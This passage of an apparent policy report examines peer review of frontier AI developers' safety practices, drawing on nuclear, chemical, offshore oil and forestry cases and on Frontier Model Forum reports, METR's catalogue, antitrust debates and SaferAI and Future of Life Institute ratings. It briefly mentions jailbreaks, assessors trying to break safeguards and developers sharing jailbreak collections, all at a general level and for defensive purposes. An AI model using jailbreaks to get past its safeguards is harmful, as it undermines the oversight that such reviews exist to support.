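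Their method is also limited because it assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants, and because it uses the number of employees as a rough substitute for output. But other measures of pollution gave similar results. Neither study covers the programme after 2002, when it introduced certification by outsiders.

### Norwegian offshore oil

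American nuclear operators mostly run reactors of a few well-known types. Oil companies operating off Norway change their equipment and methods much more often, and they depend on many specialist contractors. Neither the companies nor the regulator can list all the dangers in advance, which makes this industry more like frontier AI than nuclear power is. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) examines how Norway tries to learn about such dangers before they cause a disaster.

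The regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, sets general requirements and makes each operator responsible for meeting them. It avoids endorsing particular solutions so that companies keep looking for better ones. Since 2001 it has also published an annual report on risk across the industry, based on warning signs such as small gas leaks. It adds new measures as it learns. For example, in 2006 it surveyed wells run by seven operators, found weakened safety barriers in 18% of them, and later added a traffic-light rating for wells to the report.

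The work on leaks shows what companies can gain by pooling their experience. In 1996 the industry began to register every oil or gas leak above 0.1 kilograms per second, the rate at which a dangerous cloud can easily form. The number of leaks rose until 2000. Between 2003 and 2008 the regulator and the industry association ran separate projects to identify causes and train workers. Leaks became less frequent during the projects but more frequent again in the following years.

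In 2011 the association and the major operators began a more thorough study, analysing 33 leaks from 2008 to 2012 for which companies had complete investigation reports. Equipment failure caused about 20% of the leaks, while people working on the equipment caused about 60%. In 59% of these human-error cases the fault lay in the preparation, such as an out-of-date drawing, compared with 27% in which workers made the mistake during the job. A single company with a handful of leaks would have struggled to see this pattern. A working group from the major operators turned the findings into a common guideline, and the regulator now refers to the project's material.

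Drilling managers have exchanged experience in a similar way since 2002, when 13 operating companies joined a new forum. One group that grew out of the forum meets monthly to analyse recent incidents in which a company nearly lost control of a well. It publishes some of these incidents as detailed case studies, with instrument readings from the critical moments, and asks readers whether they would have reached the same conclusion as the crew.

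Taking part is voluntary, however. Some companies do not let their managers attend, and others decide only at the last moment how much to reveal. No company has to investigate leaks in the recommended way or act on another company's incident. The gap in leak performance between the best and worst companies had widened. In American nuclear power, by contrast, plants must report dangerous events to the NRC, the NRC warns the other operators, and peer reviewers check how each plant has responded.

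The regulator did not fill this gap, because it dealt mainly with one operator at a time. An incident on the Snorre A platform in 2004 could have been disastrous. In 2010 gas entered a well in the Gullfaks field and reached the surface, and only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe. Sabel and colleagues found very similar failures to share information behind both incidents. They argue that the regulator could have made incident reporting compulsory under operators' existing duty to manage safety.

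Since 1997, employees of US airlines have been able to report their own departures from procedure in return for lenient treatment. A committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the federal aviation regulator decides what to do about each report, and if they cannot agree, the regulator decides. The leniency gives employees a reason to report, and the committee prevents the airline from ignoring what they report.

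The Norwegian study is a case history with no comparison group, and Sabel is one of the main proponents of experimentalism. The study gives good evidence that pooled reports can uncover causes that companies had missed, but only weak evidence that the new forums have made drilling safer. Sabel and colleagues left open whether these efforts would develop into a safer system.

### Forest certification

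In forestry, much of the pressure came from customers. In the early 1990s, after governments had failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests, environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to certify timber from well-managed forests. The timber industry created its own schemes, many of them under an umbrella body called PEFC. A timber company could choose among the schemes and had a reason to prefer the easiest.

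Retailers, government purchasing agencies and industry associations then compared the schemes in public. According to Sabel and Zeitlin, this led the industry schemes to raise their standards and the FSC to make certification cheaper and more practical. The comparison had exposed lax rules in the industry schemes and unnecessary costs in the FSC's. The schemes still differed on some key issues.

A later study, *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020), complicates this picture. It compares the FSC's American standard with that of the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the American industry association founded, on 48 social and environmental issues between 2008 and 2016. It distinguishes between the range of issues a standard covers, how many of those issues have mandatory requirements, and how demanding the requirements are.

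The two standards covered similar issues, and the range of issues hardly changed. Both added mandatory requirements, but the FSC added more, so the gap between them grew. The FSC's additions were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's may have benefited them. On indigenous peoples' rights, for example, the FSC required free, prior and informed consent, while the SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect those rights.

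Comparing only the topics covered would therefore suggest that the industry scheme was catching up, even though the two standards' binding requirements were moving apart. Anyone who compares AI developers' safety frameworks by their headings could make the same mistake. Judge-Lord and colleagues looked only at written requirements, so their results do not show how strictly auditors applied them or whether the forests were in better condition.

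Overdevest and Zeitlin (2012), in *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime*, write that participants in experimentalist peer review who make poor progress should have to show that they are taking corrective measures informed by their peers' experience. This supports the duty to adopt a better practice or explain why not. Under public benchmarking, the forest schemes had no such duty to each other. They changed because buyers might otherwise reject the timber they certified, and later because of new laws against trade in illegal timber.

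### What separated success from failure

The four cases differ in who judged performance and in what could happen to a participant that fell behind.

| Case | Who judged performance | Pressure on those who fell behind | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | INPO teams with staff from other operators | Low rank among peers, insurance costs, possible closure by the NRC | Large improvement, but the cause is uncertain |
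| US chemicals, to 2001 | Each company assessed itself | Gentle persuasion | No measurable benefit |
| Norwegian offshore oil | Industry specialists, with the regulator monitoring operators separately | No duty to act on shared lessons | Better knowledge of causes, uneven use of it |
| Forest certification | Retailers, purchasing agencies and industry associations | Possible loss of buyers | Stricter written standards |

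A shared reputation alone was not enough. Chemical companies also had one, and they all suffered for it after Bhopal. King and Lenox point out that a trade association worried about its reputation can try to change public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Nuclear operators had more at stake, because an accident could have ended their business.

Even in nuclear power, newcomers may not feel the same pressure. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

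INPO and Responsible Care differed most clearly in what happened to poor performers. King and Lenox suggest that industry schemes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. Competitors are poorly placed to impose penalties because they may use them to gain an advantage, and antitrust law often limits how far they can punish one another. INPO could rely on the NRC and insurers, and the forest schemes had to satisfy large buyers.

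Legal pressure without peer review can also work for a while. Massachusetts and 13 other states required companies to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Sabel and colleagues cite a study by Lori Bennear, which found that the planning requirements cut toxic releases by 30%, but only for the first six years. Companies seem to have found some easy reductions while planning, but the laws did not make them keep looking for more.

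Operating experience matters because it helps reviewers recognise weak practices that look fine on paper. INPO's visiting operators and Norway's drilling managers can do this. Responsible Care had many experts at its meetings, but it did not send them to inspect one another's plants.

The evidence on secrecy is less clear. INPO's reviewers wrote more frankly once fewer people could read their reports. But King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was failing only by using emissions data that federal law made companies publish. A scheme could keep reviews confidential but publish data on results, so that outsiders wouldn't have to take the industry's word that the reviews worked.

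Four cases cannot establish which condition matters most. INPO had strong sanctions, a shared threat, a powerful regulator and experienced reviewers, while Responsible Care had a milder shared threat and little else. Their results could have differed about as much even if only one of INPO's other advantages had mattered.

Some of these conditions hold among frontier AI developers. There are only a few developers, their staff have the experience to judge one another's safety cases, and a disaster involving one company's model could bring harsh rules for all. But Ellis argues that INPO is hard to copy because utilities served different regions, used almost identical technology, had no trade secrets to protect and had been through the same crisis. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, guard their methods closely and have had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. Governments'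 powers over them are also newer and less settled than the NRC's power to close a plant. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, could host confidential comparisons, but it would struggle to punish its members, for the same reasons the chemical association did. Penalties would probably have to come from governments, insurers or large customers. Developers might also accept former employees or independent specialists as reviewers more readily than a rival's current staff.

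## Industry reports and side-by-side reading of company policies

The frontier AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Unlike the institute set up by American nuclear operators, which inspects plants, the Forum mostly writes reports. These describe how its members manage severe risks from AI. METR, which is outside the industry, does something similar by comparing twelve companies' policies side by side, but neither group scores the companies.

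### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose job is to identify best practices, support standards, advance the science of AI safety, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. According to its *Annual Report* for 2024–2025, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety and intends to contribute. These criteria do not commit members to adopting any practice the Forum describes.

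The Forum's board has six members, one from each company, and most work on policy. For example, Anthropic's representative is its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's is its head of national security policy. The companies therefore govern the organization that describes their practices. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which might pay for a small staff to convene experts and write reports, but not for much inspection of six large companies.

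The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative funded by its founding members and several philanthropists. One grant went towards a test of 322 questions on practical problems in virology. Developers' safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, and it gives developers a common measure.

Working groups produce much of what the Forum publishes. In its biology workstream, specialists from inside and outside the companies met bi-monthly to discuss threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards, and their discussions informed three issue briefs. One brief sorted the existing tests into types. Another proposed which test results companies should publish, which they should share only with trusted experts and which they should keep private. A May 2025 brief described the point at which a model's biological capabilities might call for closer assessment or stronger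 safeguards. The Forum's longer technical reports explain how companies can put their safety frameworks into practice. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, experts review all the group's material before publication because some details could create security risks.

Something like peer review may already happen in these meetings. A biologist from one company could tell a rival's team that its test is too easy, and the team might then change it. Outsiders would not find out, because the briefs present members' shared views and leave out who had to be persuaded.

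### Outside assessment of safety claims

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) deals most directly with how someone might review a safety case. It gives outside assessors three possible functions:

- Confirmation: the assessors check whether the developer did its own tests properly and drew the right conclusions.
- Robustness: the assessors test the model by their own methods, which can include trying to break its safeguards.
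- Supplementation: the assessors lend expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example by designing a test of biological risk.

An assessor can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests. The Forum suggests concentrating on surprising results and those close to a threshold. Assessors can also examine the method, for instance by asking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

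The most ambitious kind of confirmation is the "holistic review", which may include safety case analysis. Reviewers start with a specific claim, such as that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone make biological weapons. They trace how the developer got from its test results to that claim, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The Forum lists common mistakes, such as citing only the favourable results, arguing in a circle, and assuming that attackers won't think of simple tricks. Developers may also treat a failure to find danger as proof that there is none, as Feakins and colleagues complain.

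The Forum openly acknowledges the limits of these reviews. Two reviewers with different backgrounds may reach different verdicts on the same argument. The documents describe safeguards as the developer designed them, and the safeguards may work less well in practice. A review also reflects a single point in time, and reviewers who don't test the model themselves will miss attacks that a hands-on tester would find.

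This is good advice for anyone reviewing a safety case, but it is much less informative about what developers do. The report covers approaches that various members have "used or considered", so it may include practices that no member has adopted. A reader cannot tell which members, if any, have commissioned a holistic review. The Forum says it is describing "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards" and that such standards do not yet exist. It also acknowledges that members want different things from outside assessors and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare.

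Developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment should go, and the Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. An assessor could still ask hard questions, but only if the developer had agreed to answer them.

### The cyber report of 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is more specific. It names all six members and quotes the thresholds in their published frameworks as of January 2026. A threshold is the level of capability or possible harm at which the company promises further action. Microsoft has four levels and OpenAI two, and the table below gives the one each company calls "high". A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

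| Developer | What the model could do at the threshold | Attacker's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Moderate, such as undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Not stated |
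| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network unaided, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or enable fraud on a large scale | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium |
| OpenAI | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking by automating whole attacks or the discovery and use of flaws | Not stated |

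The Forum sees an emerging consensus on two thresholds, one for models that significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one for models that can carry out a whole attack by themselves. The quotations support the consensus on automation better than the one on inexperienced attackers. Only Amazon and Microsoft mention the attacker's skill, and Amazon means someone with a fair amount of training. The companies have similar worries, but a model could plausibly cross one company's threshold and stay below another's.

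The wording of the thresholds makes this worse, because several depend on whether the model's help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum admits that each developer has to judge what these words mean. It suggests that the industry agree on a definition.

The developers' evidence is also hard to compare. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks, that members have cited in their documents. The list is incomplete, but only two of the nine appear under more than one company. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite SWE-bench Verified, which tests general software engineering. The Forum does not give scores, and it warns that results from hacking exercises are hard to compare between companies because developers give their models different tools and instructions.

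These findings are more useful because they name the companies. In theory, a peer reviewer would now ask Google DeepMind why its threshold does not specify an attacker, or Microsoft why it does not use a benchmark that its rivals use. The Forum instead lists these matters as areas for further work by the whole industry.

### What the Forum has not published

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports at the end of July 2026. None of the titles suggests a ranking of members or a comparison of complete safety cases. The cyber report names members when it quotes their published policies, but it does not compare how they argued that a particular model was safe.

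That leaves a large gap for peer review. Suppose two members tested similar models and got similar scores, but only one concluded that it needed new safeguards. Readers of the Forum's reports would have no way to notice, and neither company would have to explain its conclusion. Phrases such as "most frameworks" or "several firms" could also hide a company that lagged behind the others.

Descriptions of common practice can also be limited to what every member is comfortable with. A report written to find consensus will cover what the companies already share, while peer reviewers would be most interested in the one company that does something better. The Forum's approach makes more sense in a young field without shared terminology, because developers have to agree on what a threshold or a safeguard test is before they can compare them.

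The reports could still influence required standards indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum has commented on several US government proposals, and it presented its approach in the slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* at a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. If an agency adopted a practice from these documents, the practice might bind developers who had never agreed to it. The agency would make the decision, but the Forum's members would have had early input.

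### Sharing information in confidence

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share some safety information privately. It covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats: attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and the people behind them.
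- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks.

If one company's staff discover a jailbreak that might work on other models, they can warn their rivals, who can test their own models and fix the problem. The company that shares the jailbreak reveals little about its products and can expect similar warnings in return.

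In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test prompts for questions about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad ends. It planned to invite other frontier developers to take part.

In May, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) set out nine permitted uses for shared information, all related to safety or security. For instance, companies may use the information to improve their tests and safeguards or to revise their internal policies. According to the Forum, the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

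That may be true, but neither publication gives an example of an improvement, the number of reports members shared or the names of the members that shared most. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote in its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that the details of how the agreement is used were unclear. The later publications explain the rules more than the results. The Forum could publish totals by type and cause, like those in the Norwegian study of gas leaks, without revealing how any jailbreak works.

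The agreement is deliberately narrow. The Forum argues that a limited scope brings together the teams who can fix a problem and gives them information they can act on. It also warns that companies will stop sharing if they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or losing competitive advantage, and it advises against rules that would require companies to report information to the government because they shared it with each other. The EU's workplace safety agency encountered the same difficulty.

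A developer could learn through the agreement that its rivals had discovered a dangerous capability, which might mean its own safety case was wrong. It would still be free to do nothing, because the nine permitted uses limit what a company may do with the information, and the Forum mentions no duty to act on it or to explain a decision not to act.

### METR's catalogue of company policies

METR takes a more open approach in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The December 2025 version covers twelve companies, including all six members of the Forum and others such as xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere and the South Korean company Naver. METR identifies nine recurring elements in their policies, lists which companies include each one and quotes the relevant passages. It also includes the matching parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and of a California law, so readers can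 compare a company's wording with an official text.

All twelve policies include safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven include measures to protect the model from theft. More demanding commitments are less common. Nine companies set conditions under which they would halt deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI set conditions only for deployment. Only seven policies address how to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, which any inability argument depends on.

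METR's quotations are more informative than its counts because, as with the American forest standards, a count of topics can hide large differences in substance. METR counts Cohere, for example, among the twelve companies with safeguards for deployment, but Cohere's policy concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, while most of the other policies deal with catastrophes.

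The quotations also show where individual companies stand on disputes that the Frontier Model Forum describes in general terms. One dispute is over which baseline to use when judging whether a model adds to danger. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) leaves open whether a company should measure against a fixed point in the past or against whatever is available now. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful company while its rivals go ahead. A moving baseline avoids this, but it allows "risk creep," in which each new model adds only a little to the danger from existing ones and the total keeps rising.

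In the text METR quotes, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons, comparing how much a model would help a novice with how much the tools available in 2021 would. Amazon's cyber threshold, as quoted in the Forum's later report, instead refers to help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which would presumably include rival AI models. A reviewer with both passages could ask each company to defend its choice of baseline.

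METR points out some differences, such as the heavy reliance of xAI and Magic on numerical benchmarks, but does not say whose approach is better. Readers can therefore check every quotation without having to accept METR's view of what a good policy looks like. This is useful because METR has a stake in the subject, having introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. However, it also leaves companies with no criticism to answer. External ratings do give scores, though their judgements are easier to dispute.

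A catalogue of policies also goes out of date. METR's December edition quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. Checking whether a company kept its promises requires evidence that companies mostly do not publish. METR looks at such evidence in some of its other reviews.

### Commercial secrecy and competition law

Developers have good commercial reasons to keep that evidence from one another. A full safety case for an unreleased model would show a rival what the model can do, how its safeguards work and perhaps roughly when it will launch. A rival's staff could expect to see less than independent assessors do, and even for those assessors the Forum recommends protecting training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also concedes that assessors sometimes cannot repeat a test because doing so would expose the company's methods.

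Competition law is a different problem, because US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, without much asking why they were made. They judge most others by whether they harm competition more than they help it, a test called the "rule of reason". A safety benefit does not fit easily into that test. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly built structures.

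AI developers now face an antitrust lawsuit. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California, for themselves and other subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to make slower progress than competition would have produced (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

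Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI disagreed that a waiver was necessary. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes OpenAI's policy chief saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together for several weeks.

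Two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, proposed a limited antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, about cyber and biological threats, and about attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The proposal resembles the Forum's agreement more than a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year, but in mid-September Bloomberg wrote that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of 2026.

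The Trump administration was hostile to anything broader. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Department of Justice, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's suspicion that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors.

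In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts answer a question about competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Some recommended the existing procedures through which companies can ask the Department of Justice or the FTC for its view of a plan before carrying it out. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, with the engineers' case in mind, doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against harm to competition.

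The Chamber asked about slowing releases, so the answers do not settle how the law treats developers who only compare evidence. For them, the main problem may be legal uncertainty. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint safety testing and information sharing that are clearly beneficial. The agencies have withdrawn their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and were still working on new ones in July 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, has asked them to explicitly protect AI safety work in the new guidelines. But the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

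### Which kinds of pooling are riskiest

The legal risk depends mostly on what competitors agree to do with the information they share, and it is highest when they agree on what to release or when. If two developers promised each other that neither would launch a model until both had passed a review, customers would have fewer products to choose from for a while, and a court might not care that the motive was safety. Exchanging future prices, launch dates or product plans is also dangerous, because it helps companies coordinate without a formal agreement.

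Common safety standards are less risky, but they still carry some risk. Industries routinely set technical standards, and one of the Chamber's experts thought that a standard-setting organisation might be able to deal with AI safety under existing law. The risk arises if large companies choose requirements that they can easily afford but newcomers cannot. For example, if six established developers jointly set a minimum period of outside testing, they would need to show that it was necessary and that smaller companies could meet it.

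Warnings about particular jailbreaks, security flaws or test methods carry the least antitrust risk, because they reveal little about a company's commercial plans and each recipient can decide for itself how to respond. The Forum's agreement covers only this kind of information, and the Forum says it designed the agreement to comply with antitrust law.

Peer review would be more than an exchange of tips if it could require developers to adopt better practices and to delay releases, but rivals who imposed these requirements on each other would be taking a serious legal risk. The risk is much lower if developers compare their evidence and a regulator then decides what to require. Each company would be obeying the law, and its customers could not complain that it had made a private deal with its competitors.

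## External ratings of developers' safety frameworks

Outside raters can say openly which company has the better practice. They do not compete with the companies, so they run little risk under antitrust law. Two organisations regularly rate frontier developers, though companies are free to ignore their ratings. SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, scores the promises companies make in their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute grades a broader record, including the tests companies have run and the harms linked to their products.

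### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI. The version of March 2026 has 65 criteria in four groups, and each group counts for a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: how the company finds and describes possible dangers.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it needs stronger safeguards.
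- Risk treatment: the safeguards against theft, misuse and loss of control, and how the company checks that they work.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

The criteria come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, who drew on practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was.

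The scale for each criterion has seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company scores 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, and 50% if it covers the subject fairly well but leaves important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One criterion is whether the company has described, at least in words, the most harm it would accept from each kind of risk. Meta scored 75% because it lists catastrophic outcomes that it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

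One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two others checked every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies. SaferAI published all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies), each with quotations from the company's framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggestion for improvement.

### Results for the twelve companies

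Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, followed by Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%.

These scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, since they compare a young industry with others that have had decades to develop their methods. For each group of criteria, the table shows the median score, the best company and the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice of any rated company on every criterion.

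| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

The criterion most relevant to safety cases is whether a framework shows that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the level the company accepts. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it partly explains why a given capability needs a given level of security. OpenAI and Meta scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. Most of these companies therefore promise tests and safeguards without arguing that the two together are enough.

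No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk it had not already thought of, or for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference.

Good practices are scattered across the industry. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards the company uses. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Naver says it will evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the study considers leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The leaders might learn from these companies, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company with weaker models may find it easier to make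 ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

### The peer ceiling

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a score sheet using SaferAI's criteria. The worked example below uses scores from that sheet on three equally weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every key risk has a named owner | 25% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
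| A management committee on risk meets regularly | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| The company has a set procedure for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Average | 33% | 37% | 28% | 58% |

Meta has the best average, 37%. A company that copied xAI's approach to risk owners, Meta's committee and either Meta's or Anthropic's decision procedure would score 58%. The same calculation for the full study's twelve companies and 65 criteria, with unequal weights, gives 51%. That is almost three times the median and well above Anthropic's 34%.

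This calculation comes closer to experimentalist benchmarking than any other published comparison of frameworks. It bases the standard on what companies have already chosen to promise, so a company that lags behind cannot easily argue that a practice is premature or impossible. SaferAI also names the company with the better practice and quotes the passage, so Meta's staff would know whose text to read. In a real peer review, however, Meta would also have to adopt the practice or explain why it had not, and the companies would have helped choose the criteria.

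The 51% figure also appears to be too low. It is the average of the four ceilings in the table of results, but the ceiling given for risk analysis, 28%, is OpenAI's own score. Other companies beat OpenAI on several criteria in that group. For instance, G42 scored 90% for describing the security that each level of capability requires, while OpenAI scored 10%. By the study's own definition, the ceiling for risk analysis must be higher than 28%, which would raise the overall figure.

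The mistake affects a conclusion that Stelling and colleagues draw from the narrow gap between the median and the ceiling in risk analysis. They suggest that companies have not adopted good governance methods that already exist, whereas good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet. Part of that contrast comes from the mistaken calculation, but the near-zero scores on measurable safeguard targets do support their view that some methods are still missing.

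Another weakness is that the peer ceiling can fall. xAI rewrote its framework in August 2025 and scored 25% for naming risk owners in the March 2026 study. The best score among the three companies in the example fell from 75% to 50%, although nobody had shown that naming risk owners was a bad idea. Microsoft's 75% kept the ceiling from falling for the whole group of twelve. A common rule would have preserved the better practice even if every company had later dropped it.

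The ceiling combines the highest score on each criterion, so any scores that the researchers set too generously raise it. A company that reached the ceiling would still score 0% for protecting the independence of outside testers, because no rated company has a practice for it to copy.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey.

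Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. It does not publish individual grades, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

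The table sets the results beside SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | SaferAI score, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No framework |
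| xAI | D | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No framework |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 points short of a C+ and higher than the 2.10 it received in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) of the previous summer. xAI's decline over the same year is much clearer, from 1.23 to 0.65, while Meta rose from 1.06 to 1.32. The institute also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, and one new expert during that time, so changes in score may not be due entirely to the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) of December ranked Anthropic first in every area, but by the following July OpenAI had overtaken it in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and used more varied outside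 testers.

The grades for frameworks are harder to interpret than SaferAI's scores. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks, but both got a D- because the experts gave them some credit for their safety teams and for general commitments the companies had signed. xAI had published a framework and got only a slightly better grade.

The Index is more useful on what companies have done. Its risk assessment section covers the tests companies ran on their leading models rather than the tests they promised. No company had run a trial with those models to measure how much AI helps people do something dangerous, like the comparison of novices in the example of developers A and B. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had already been using a model widely for some time when outside testers finished their work. A peer reviewer could ask companies specific questions about these findings.

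### Other ratings and a rubric

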